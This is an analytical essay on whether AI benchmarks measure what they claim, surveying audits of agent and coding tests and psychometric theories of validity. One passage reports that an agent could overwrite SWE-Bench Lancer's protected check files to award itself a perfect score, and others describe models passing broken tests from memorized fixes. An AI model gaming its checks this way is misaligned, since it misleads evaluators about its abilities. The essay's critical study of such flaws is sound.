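Reuel and colleagues gave their lowest score, 5.5 points, to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 11.0 to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Companies have often reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. But these scores don't measure validity. Reuel and colleagues weighted every criterion equally, including ones such as licences and contact details, so a well-documented benchmark could score high and still measure the wrong thing. They say that judging construct validity would take experts in each subject and is beyond their scope.

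The 445-paper review's other weakness is its coverage. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, work in specialist journals, and everything after 2024. That excludes many of the tests people now use to judge AI agents, systems that use tools and take many steps to finish a task.

### Tests of agents

Some later reviews cover part of this gap. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits the validity of an agent test into two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that it passes the automatic check if and only if it has completed the task. A benchmark needs both, because its score records only whether agents passed the check.

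They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. In τ-bench, for example, an agent handles airline customers' requests, some of which are impossible to grant. If a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, so it passes if the booking is unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the booking unchanged, and such an agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

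SWE-Lancer, a test of programming, kept its checks in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password and give itself a perfect score. Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld included tasks on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks, lowering one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues chose benchmarks that leading companies used or that had won awards, so the seven-in-ten figure isn't an estimate for all agent tests. They also counted a benchmark as having a problem if it had a single flaw of the relevant kind, and some flaws were small. Those in WebArena, for example, inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. Still, popular benchmarks clearly contained serious mistakes.

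Reviews that reach into 2026 have narrower aims. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) covers 27 papers on 19 benchmarks or evaluation frameworks, mainly to classify the ways agents fail. It says it is not a systematic review, and only four of its papers are mainly about measurement. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 44 agent benchmarks by whether they score each turn, each milestone or the whole attempt, and finds few that score turns or milestones. Neither review updates the figures on definitions and evidence, so it's hard to say whether authors have improved since 2024.

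There are some signs that benchmark authors can defend what they measure. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents a benchmark of whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science, and goes through Zhu and colleagues' checklist in an appendix. The agent had no access to the final test data, and a separate agent computed the scores. Another agent inspected every run for cheating, and the authors compared its verdicts with human judgement. The paper also reports variation between runs and identifies its main gap as the lack of a comparison with human researchers. All of this is self-reported, but it gives readers specific claims to check.

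### When the definition is clear and the test is still wrong

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a real bug in a software project, which is easier to define than reasoning or harmlessness. The model gets the original bug report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 such problems and in 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

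By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 percent and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation of the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

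Most of the flaws made the tests reject good answers. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who fixed the fault correctly but gave the function another name would fail. In another, the original repair fixed three faults and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and faulty problems are likely to be hard, so it should not be extended to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the 500. Selecting hard problems also made it difficult to find tests so lenient that wrong answers pass, because models would tend to pass them. Zhu and colleagues cite separate research in which agents passed 5.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems without a correct repair.

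If those 82 problems were really impossible, the highest score anyone could honestly get would be about 84 percent, not far above the best published result. Yet OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been nearly impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI also used another model to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of the benchmark. All three could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

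OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and only those received a close review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the full set, while a separate team of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. Both percentages count every unflagged task as sound, so the true share could be higher.

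Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3 percent of all tasks, so even if they passed every sound one, they must also have passed more than a quarter of the broken ones, by the lower count. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, and for others a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Some flaws therefore raise scores while others lower them, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct a score.

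OpenAI conducted both audits and has a stake in the result. It sells coding models, and a finding that the tests reject correct work excuses some of those models' failures. But OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified, and it reported contamination in its own model. Anyone can compare its published examples with the public code.

OpenAI's criticism also has some outside support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an individual who audited all of SWE-bench Pro, reports that 15 to 24 percent of its cases are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it leaves out tests that are too lenient. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

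Similar mistakes turn up in scientific benchmarks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software set-up. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, that the benchmark's authors confirmed, even though nine subject experts had helped to check the tasks before release. In one task, the agent had to list drugs by their chemical notation, but the scoring program looked for the drug's ordinary name.

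Tu and colleagues suspect that people who have already solved a problem find it hard to notice what their instructions leave out. This would explain why repeated expert review misses such defects, since each part can look fine by itself. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five language models together found 20 of the 24 issues that human experts had identified, for under $15. Phylo, a company where some of the paper's authors work, did the expert review, though they say it was independent of their tool. They still want experts to judge whatever the models flag. Both models and experts may miss defects, so a benchmark that passes such an audit may still contain some.

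## Rival theories of what makes a test valid

An auditor can discover that a scoring program looks for the wrong name. But whether a set of logic puzzles without such defects measures reasoning depends on what it takes for a test to measure something, and psychologists have disagreed about that for decades. Three of their theories now appear in arguments about AI. One defines a construct by its relations to other things, another treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from scores, and a third requires that the construct exist and cause the scores.

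### A construct's place in a network

Cronbach and Meehl wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) to help psychologists who measure traits such as anxiety. A firm that tests how well applicants handle blocks can check whether high scorers become good workers, but nobody has an equally trustworthy standard for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl therefore define a construct by the laws in which it occurs, and they call the system of laws a nomological network. These laws connect constructs to one another or to things anyone can observe, such as sweating. At least some laws must involve observations, or nobody could test the network.

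In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, scores on an imaginary Test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation helps predict sweaty palms, but it doesn't show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students also dread failing. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit anxiety much better than ambition.

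Correlations can also put limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the construct. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity, so creativity's share is at most 84 percent. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that takes some creativity, a tentative lower limit for that share is 0.60², or 36 percent.

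A failed prediction may mean that the test does not measure the construct, that the network is wrong, or that the experiment was flawed. Researchers can revise the network, but that changes the meaning of the construct, so Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data to test the revision.

### Conclusions and uses

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick made this idea central to his theory in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. For them, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of scores, so one conclusion from a score may be valid and another invalid. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar view as widely held and supported by several professional organisations in educational and psychological testing.

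In Kane's method, the evaluator first sets out every step from the score to the intended conclusion, along with the assumptions each step needs, and then gives evidence for and against those assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed span can make the bridge impassable even if the others are sound.

The theory covers both the beliefs and the decisions that people base on test scores. Suppose a high score shows that a chatbot knows the rules on housing benefit. A city that wants to deploy it must still ask whether it works equally well for claimants who write poor English, and whether staff will stop checking its answers. Critics object that this makes validity too broad, because it mixes what a test measures with the ethics of using it.

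### Existence and causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Bathroom scales meet this standard because people have weight, and differences in weight change the reading.

Borsboom finds networks inadequate because theories in psychology are much vaguer than those in physics. In his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, he calls psychology's networks "nomological sketchwork", loosely defined notions with largely unspecified connections. Such a system is consistent with too many interpretations to determine what "general intelligence" means. Cronbach and Meehl had already conceded that psychology works with crude and half-explicit laws, but they argued that even an incomplete network gives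 a construct whatever meaning it has.

### What each theory would ask of one claim

Suppose a model solves 90 percent of a new set of logic puzzles, and its developer announces that it reasons well.

A follower of Cronbach and Meehl would ask what the developer thinks reasoning is related to. The developer might predict that models that do well on the puzzles also do well at planning and at continuing number sequences, and that puzzle scores correlate only weakly with tact. Someone would then test many models on all four and compare the correlations with the predictions.

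A follower of Kane would ask what the developer wants people to conclude. If the conclusion is that the model can find contradictions in contracts, the evidence should include real contracts of the kinds lawyers handle. If a law firm plans to dismiss its junior staff because of that conclusion, it also needs evidence about the consequences of mistakes and who would bear them.

A follower of Borsboom would want to know what in the model causes the scores. Researchers might suppress the part of the network that supposedly does the reasoning, then check whether the puzzle score falls while the model's recall of facts stays the same. Comparing models is even harder, because differences in an attribute they share would have to cause the differences in their scores, and two models might solve the puzzles in different ways.

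The theories can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. If the correlations across 50 models match every prediction but nobody has found what causes them, a follower of Cronbach and Meehl has good grounds to accept the claim, but a follower of Borsboom doesn't. A follower of Kane might accept it for one purpose and reject it for another.

### Freiesleben's argument for networks

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks Cronbach and Meehl's theory is the best one for current research on language models. His argument goes roughly like this:

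1. When people hear that a model "reasons", they understand the word as they would for a person. They expect it to solve many kinds of problem and to have related capabilities, such as a good memory. Anyone who uses the word needs evidence that supports those expectations.
2. Borsboom's theory demands too much, because nobody has shown that anything inside a language model corresponds to reasoning in general.
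3. Messick and Kane's theory provides too little, because it explains how to defend conclusions about reasoning but gives little help in saying what reasoning is.
4. A network does say what reasoning is, without assuming that it exists as a thing inside the model.
5. Researchers can build such a network for language models, starting from an established theory of human abilities.

He concludes that researchers should design the network before they write the benchmark.

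Freiesleben considers several defences of the causal theory. Supporters could point to interpretability research, which looks for mechanisms inside models, but so far it has mostly explained narrow behaviour, such as how a model adds numbers or represents the Golden Gate Bridge. They could instead say that nobody should speak of measuring capabilities in models, but Freiesleben thinks this would discard a useful way to describe and predict what models do. Or they could treat a capability as nothing more than behaviour. But doing well on reasoning puzzles doesn't cause a model to do well on other tests, so this leaves only a pattern of associations, much like a network.

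He bases the third premise partly on Kane himself, who accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. Kane's acceptance makes the premise fairly secure, but it also suggests that the two theories are compatible.

The human theory in the fifth premise is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which Freiesleben says is widely regarded as the best-supported framework in psychometrics. It has three levels. In his account, the bottom level consists of narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism or planning several moves ahead. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning, processing speed and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). The top level is a general factor, which explains why people who are good at one of these things tend to be good at the others.

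To test reasoning in language models, researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow reasoning task and check that independently made benchmarks for the same task agree. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores. Across many models, that score should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If either prediction fails, Freiesleben says, the benchmarks or the network may be at fault, and there is no simple way to tell which.

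### Does a human theory carry over to language models?

Freiesleben suggests starting with CHC because it is a mature theory with a lot of evidence behind it, and because it helps keep the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to the ordinary one. He acknowledges that applying it to such a different kind of system is a substantial assumption, and that the right network for models may be different.

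CHC describes how abilities vary together among people, who all have broadly similar brains. Models differ in size, training data and the software around them. A developer could give a model a notepad that improves its performance on memory tests without changing the model. The correlation between memory and reasoning found in people might then disappear in models, or hold for an unrelated reason such as model size.

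Two abilities can also be correlated across models even when every model is good at one and bad at the other. Freiesleben mentions research suggesting that language models can be extremely good at reasoning and very poor at working memory, and treats this as a conflict with the theory. But suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 on reasoning and 10, 15 and 20 on memory. The scores correlate perfectly, which is consistent with the network, yet anyone who expects these models to have good memories because they reason well will be badly wrong. To exclude this case, the network would also have to specify how high the scores should be relative to each other, and CHC's correlations don't provide that.

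When results conflict with the network, Freiesleben suggests doubting the benchmarks first. That makes sense given how many contain errors, but if researchers always did this, no result could count against the human theory. If they revised the network instead, they would change the meaning of "reasoning" and so weaken one of the reasons for starting from a human theory.

Freiesleben and Zezulka are more cautious about comparing people with models. They say it is still unclear how "cognition" in language models works, and they agree with other researchers that nobody should simply give models tests designed for humans. Freiesleben also warns of contamination. But researchers can use CHC without using its tests, so it seems reasonable as a source of hypotheses about models. They can check whether models' scores have the structure CHC predicts, but until they do, the theory's success with humans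 is weak evidence that a benchmark measures reasoning in machines.

Supporters of the causal theory object more generally that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", a line Freiesleben quotes from Borsboom and colleagues. He replies that a real cause would produce correlations, so a network that fits the data is at least a necessary condition. He adds that even if no such cause exists, the fit partly justifies describing models in the language of human psychology. His first point doesn't answer the objection, because several incompatible causes could produce the same correlations. The second is about whether it is useful to talk as though reasoning causes the scores, not whether it does.

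He has a better answer to the charge that networks are mere sketches. Psychologists struggle to get the same people to take dozens of tests, while anyone with enough computing power can run dozens of benchmarks on the same models, and the extra data would make the correlations more precise. But Borsboom also complained that the theories are vague, and more test results won't fix that unless someone states clearly what the theory predicts.

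A follower of Kane could accept nearly all of Freiesleben's proposal and still object to his order of priorities. Freiesleben wants to clarify constructs now and borrow from Messick and Kane later, if attention shifts to the legal and ethical effects of scores. But the EU's AI Act already gives benchmarks a legal role, so those effects are a present concern.

### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues ask evaluators to begin with the claim they want to make. The claim may be about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on questions from a linear algebra textbook, or about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The bigger the gap between the claim and what the evaluator measured, the more evidence the claim needs.

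They apply this to GPQA, whose questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, using only the evidence in the original GPQA paper. Three claims need progressively more support:

- "The model is accurate on graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these subjects." The evaluator has to show that GPQA covers the subjects properly and that the results hold in the settings where people will rely on the claim.
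- "The model is accurate on scientific questions in general." This also takes evidence that GPQA scores predict other results, for instance on real graduate exams. Salaudeen and colleagues find no evidence of this kind of prediction.
- "The model has general reasoning ability." The evaluator must now also show that GPQA reflects the different parts of reasoning, agrees with other tests of it and can tell it apart from memorised knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues consider all of this unproven.

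Claims about constructs need a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI still lacks an explicit one. But they think some useful claims can be made without one. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on linear algebra, someone choosing a model for linear algebra can use the olympiad scores, even if nobody agrees on what mathematical reasoning is.

A prediction with no theory behind it, however, may fail without warning. If developers start training heavily on olympiad problems, olympiad scores may rise while linear algebra performance stays the same. Criteria can also be harder to observe than they sound. The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct repairs, even though "fixes the reported bug" seems directly measurable.

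Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the inference from score to conclusion into smaller steps. They describe five kinds, each with its own conditions for validity. In their account, an evaluator states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against them, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

| Step | What the evaluator concludes | Conditions |
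|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on more data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, come from one distribution and are plentiful enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | It would do about as well on the task in general | The benchmark captures the task, the data represent its categories and the metric reflects success |
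| Predictability | The best score so far is close to the best possible | The models are varied, the dataset is large and nobody has left out important information |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The rule reflects the costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

An evaluator rarely needs all five. For example, someone who says that image recognition is improving needs the first three. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine that claim for ImageNet and find weak points in the conceptualisation step. About 20 percent of the images could reasonably have more than one label, but each has only one official one. To compensate, the contest gives credit if any of a model's five guesses is right, so a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks.

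For claims about reasoning or morality, Freiesleben and Zezulka add a step that requires a theory of the construct and test data that represent the behaviour the theory links to that construct. A nomological network can supply the theory. In their framework, networks are therefore one part of a Kane-style argument, although Freiesleben elsewhere argues for networks as the foundation.

### Rankings without a construct

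Some researchers think a benchmark needs no theory of a construct to do its main job, as long as it ranks systems correctly. Olawale Salaudeen, the first author of *Measurement to Meaning*, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt defend this view for ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Salaudeen and Hardt took six prominent learning algorithms that had raised ImageNet scores and trained them on ImageNot, a dataset with a different distribution of images. The absolute scores were much lower, but the algorithms brought similar improvements. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that stable rankings are enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress.

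Other studies also found stable model rankings. When researchers recreated ImageNet using the original collection method, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their order stayed the same. Another team tested 16 ImageNet-trained models on other image-classification tasks and found that their rankings barely changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the argument for rankings in this case but reject the stronger claim that ImageNet error rates show error rates on images in general.

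The ranking position needs less theory than the others, but someone still has to decide which other datasets the order should hold on. A ranking that holds on holiday photographs may not hold on X-rays, and whether X-rays should count depends on what the ranking is for.

Rankings are useful to a researcher choosing between training methods, or a funder asking whether this year's methods beat last year's. They can also help a buyer draw up a shortlist, if the benchmark is close enough to the buyer's own tasks. But they don't show whether the winner is good enough. Scores of 99, 98 and 97 percent produce the same order as 40, 39 and 38, so a hospital can't tell from the order alone whether a model's error rate is low enough, and a regulator can't tell whether a model is too dangerous to release. Rankings also don't show how large the differences are. When experts allowed several correct labels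 for each ImageNet picture, the gaps between models shrank, though the rankings were largely consistent.

Evaluators also cannot assume that rankings are stable on every benchmark. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict 15-year-olds' school grades, material hardship and other outcomes from years of survey data. All of them did poorly. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time.

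The ImageNot result may not extend to language models. Salaudeen and Hardt gave every algorithm the same new training data, but leaderboards for language models usually compare finished products whose makers chose different data, some of it perhaps much closer to the test questions. In Alaa and colleagues' medical comparison, the ranking reversed between exam questions and real cases. Rankings of language models may still be stable in many areas, but someone has to check each one.

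### Can evaluators share a standard without sharing a theory?

Freiesleben and Zezulka think a causal theory defines validity, while Kane's theory provides a way to find out whether a conclusion is justified. If so, someone who accepts a causal theory can still use Kane's method to decide how much to trust a score. Salaudeen and colleagues likewise intend their framework to work for people who think constructs are real properties of AI systems and for those who think they are only agreed ways of speaking.

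Cronbach and Meehl's advice on reporting could serve as a common standard. They want a test's maker to state the proposed interpretation, how well the maker thinks the evidence supports it, and the evidence and reasoning behind that view. They also say that clear negative results should discourage people from using the test until someone resolves the problem. Followers of all three theories could accept this advice and run the same checks for contamination, faulty scoring and poor sampling.

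Evaluators who disagree about the nature of reasoning can probably still agree on a narrow claim, such as that a model's benchmark score predicts how often it will find contradictions in contracts, provided they accept the same contracts and the same marking. They might disagree about whether the effects on junior lawyers are part of validity or a separate ethical question, but a report could describe them under either heading.

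Claims about constructs are harder. Cronbach and Meehl say that public validation is impossible unless the people using a construct accept substantially the same network. In their example, one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it doesn't. AI evaluators could easily disagree in the same way. One might count a model as reasoning if it reaches correct conclusions, while another also requires that its written steps led to the answer. A model that gets the right answer first and invents the steps afterwards would meet only the first definition. With a shared reporting standard, readers could see where the two evaluators disagree, but not who is right.

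Psychology's experience also suggests that researchers may adopt a standard in name only. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack observes that the term "construct validity" is widely used, but few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network. As a result, he says, nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

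## Whether capability benchmarks measure one underlying ability

Testing a theory of what benchmarks measure requires scores from many models on many benchmarks, and public leaderboards provide them for thousands of models. Scores on different benchmarks are mostly correlated, so a model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming and general knowledge too. This may be because the benchmarks all measure a single ability, or because bigger and newer models do better at many unrelated things.

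Statistical methods can help tell these apart, but each assumes something about how an ability produces a score. These assumptions matter even within one benchmark.

### Turning answers into an ability

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who reads this share as a measure of capability has already adopted a theory, usually without saying so. The theory is normally classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early 20th century:

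observed score = true score + error

Every question counts equally, and the measurement error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. If a model's true score is 70 percent, it might get 68 on one version of a test and 73 on another, but its average over many equivalent versions will approach 70.

Item response theory lets questions count differently. In its simplest form, items differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter version adds discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability:

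chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. For example, two items might both have difficulty 0 but discriminations of 2 and 0.5. As ability rises from −1 to 1, the chance of solving the first item rises from 12 to 88 percent, while the chance of solving the second rises only from 38 to 62 percent. A right answer to the first item is therefore much better evidence of ability.

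Suppose model A solves only the first item and model B solves only the third. Both score 1/3, so classical test theory gives them the same estimate. Item response theory uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the ability that makes a model's answers most probable. For this formula, it is the ability at which the expected total discrimination of the solved items equals the model's actual total.

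| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Item solved | First | Third |
| Total discrimination of solved items | 2 | 0.5 |
| Estimated ability | 0.19 | −1.35 |
| Chance of solving each item at that ability | 59%, 55%, 52% | 6%, 21%, 34% |
| Expected total | 2(0.594) + 1(0.547) + 0.5(0.524) ≈ 2 | 2(0.063) + 1(0.206) + 0.5(0.337) ≈ 0.5 |

Three items are too few to rank models reliably. The standard errors of these estimates are roughly 0.9 and 1.5, so the gap between A and B could easily be due to chance. But the same kind of gap can appear on long tests, where the errors are small. The gap also depends entirely on the items' discriminations, which researchers have to estimate from other models' answers. If all three items had the same discrimination, A and B would get equal estimates, even if A had solved a much harder item.

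### The same answers under four theories

Jo and Wilson tried out four theories on seven small open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models attempted eight tasks. Four were elementary word puzzles, such as saying which of two words has more letters, and four came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models had done poorly. Each question came in 20 wordings or layouts.

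Under classical test theory, changes in wording should only add random error. In the experiment, accuracy with the original wording was sometimes as much as 15 points above or below the average for the variants, and the direction depended on the model and the task. On a task about judging causes, the original wording put a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model ahead of the 4-billion-parameter version, but averaging over the variants reversed the order. Jo and Wilson therefore included the variation in wording in all four analyses.

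Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. Item response theory separated some models that had similar accuracy, and it needed fewer questions to do so. One Qwen model was equally accurate at recognising sarcasm and at checking whether any of five words belonged to a category, but item response theory gave it a higher estimated ability on the category task because those questions were harder.

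The other two theories replace a single ability with a list of skills. In a cognitive diagnostic model, the researcher decides which skills each question needs. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes addition and subtraction. Someone with both skills gets it right except for an occasional slip, and someone who is missing either one can only guess. A Bayesian network model also allows some skills to depend on others.

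These two theories led to different scores for social reasoning. The models had done badly at recommending films similar to a given list. In the cognitive diagnostic analysis, only poor social reasoning could explain this. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge as a skill, so much of the failure was attributed to the models not knowing the films, and their social reasoning scores were markedly higher. Jo and Wilson used the same answers in both analyses but drew a different diagram of skills for each.

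In this experiment, the choice of theory had little effect on which model came first but greatly changed what the models seemed to be good at. The experiment covered only seven small models, so it can't show how often this happens, and Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the four theories is correct. They suggest that evaluators repeat an analysis under other plausible theories and report any conclusions that change.

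### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses almost the same formula, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the index, and Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the slope, which serves as the discrimination parameter. A computer estimates all three together from a large table of scores. If a model's capability is one unit above a benchmark's difficulty, raising the slope from 1 to 2 lifts its expected score from 73 to 88 percent.

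Assuming that benchmarks measure one underlying ability makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmarks in common. Suppose an old model has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and a new model has scores on benchmarks 3 and 4. If other models have scores on both 2 and 3, those scores show how much harder 3 is than 2, so the old and new models can be compared. The method is useful because benchmarks go out of date quickly. Once every good model scores above 90 percent on a benchmark, developers tend to stop reporting it.

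Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the OpenAI model of that name a score of 167 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. These scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same, so a model at 167 isn't 11 percent more capable than one at 150.

The index gives each model one number, C_m, because its formula allows only one. If models had two unrelated abilities, say programming and recalling facts, fitting the formula would still produce a single C_m as a compromise between them. The second ability would show up in the prediction errors, with some models consistently scoring higher than predicted on programming benchmarks and lower on factual ones. A good index therefore needs a separate check that one number is enough.

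### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is the usual way to make that check. It starts from the correlations between tests and looks for a small number of latent variables, or factors, that could have produced them. The basic equation is

x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of test scores, f is its list of values on the factors, and e is a list of errors that each affect only one test. L contains the loadings, which are the weights that connect each factor to each test.

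Suppose three tests load on a single factor at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each pair of tests should correlate at the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Researchers start with the correlations and work back to the loadings. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that comes from the factor. Here the shares are 81, 64 and 49 percent, an average of 65 percent.

Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that this method has no error term. It therefore counts the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an awkward answer format, as part of some capability. On the three tests above, the first principal component explains 76 percent of the variance, while the factor explains 65 percent.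 Other studies report a factor's share of only the variance that the tests have in common, which would be 100 percent here because there is only one factor. A higher percentage in one study than in another may therefore be due to the method.

Analysts also have some freedom in how they describe the factors. For example, a programming test might load at 0.8 on one factor and 0.2 on another, while a history test loads at 0.2 and 0.8. Their correlation is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. An analyst could read these loadings as one skill for programming and another for history. If the analyst rotates the factors by 45 degrees, both tests load at about 0.71 on one factor, and they load at 0.42 and −0.42 on the other, which looks like a general ability plus a contrast between programming and history. The correlation is still 0.32, so the data fit both descriptions equally well.

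Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether mental tests measure one underlying ability. That year, Charles Spearman proposed a general factor behind people's scores, which he called g, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component in an analysis of such scores typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance.

Krakauer distinguishes the statistical claim about g, that tests correlate and so one number summarises much of the pattern, from the causal claim that a single capacity produces the correlations. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued against the causal claim, proposing that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. If two tests each use 60 out of 100 independent, equally important processes and share 36 of them, their scores will correlate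 at 36/60, or 0.6, without any general capacity.

### One factor or eight

Language models' scores have a general factor in the statistical sense, at least on popular benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, collected scores for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis website. To decide how many factors to keep, they used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data. Only one factor met this test. It explained 75 percent of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many standard benchmarks measure the same thing.

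Krakauer found an even stronger pattern in a smaller sample. He gathered scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and science. The first principal component explained 90 percent of the variance in those scores. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in it, from 0.44 to 0.46.

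The paper's title comes from a second analysis, in which Krakauer divided the models into four periods and used four benchmarks. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 percent from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised when developers began training them to reason at length before answering. But the last period contains only four models, and with random scores for four models on four benchmarks, the first component would explain between half and two-thirds of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

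The correlations could also have fallen because several of these benchmarks were close to their ceilings by 2024. When all the models score around 90 percent, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so correlations drop even if the models' abilities are as closely connected as before.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors underlying the scores, with labels such as "long-document comprehension", "social and ethical judgment" and "graduate-level reasoning". Tasks with similar formats sometimes loaded on different factors. GPQA and TriviaQA both ask factual questions, but GPQA loaded on graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA on long-document comprehension. Two models with almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, had clearly different profiles across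 the eight factors.

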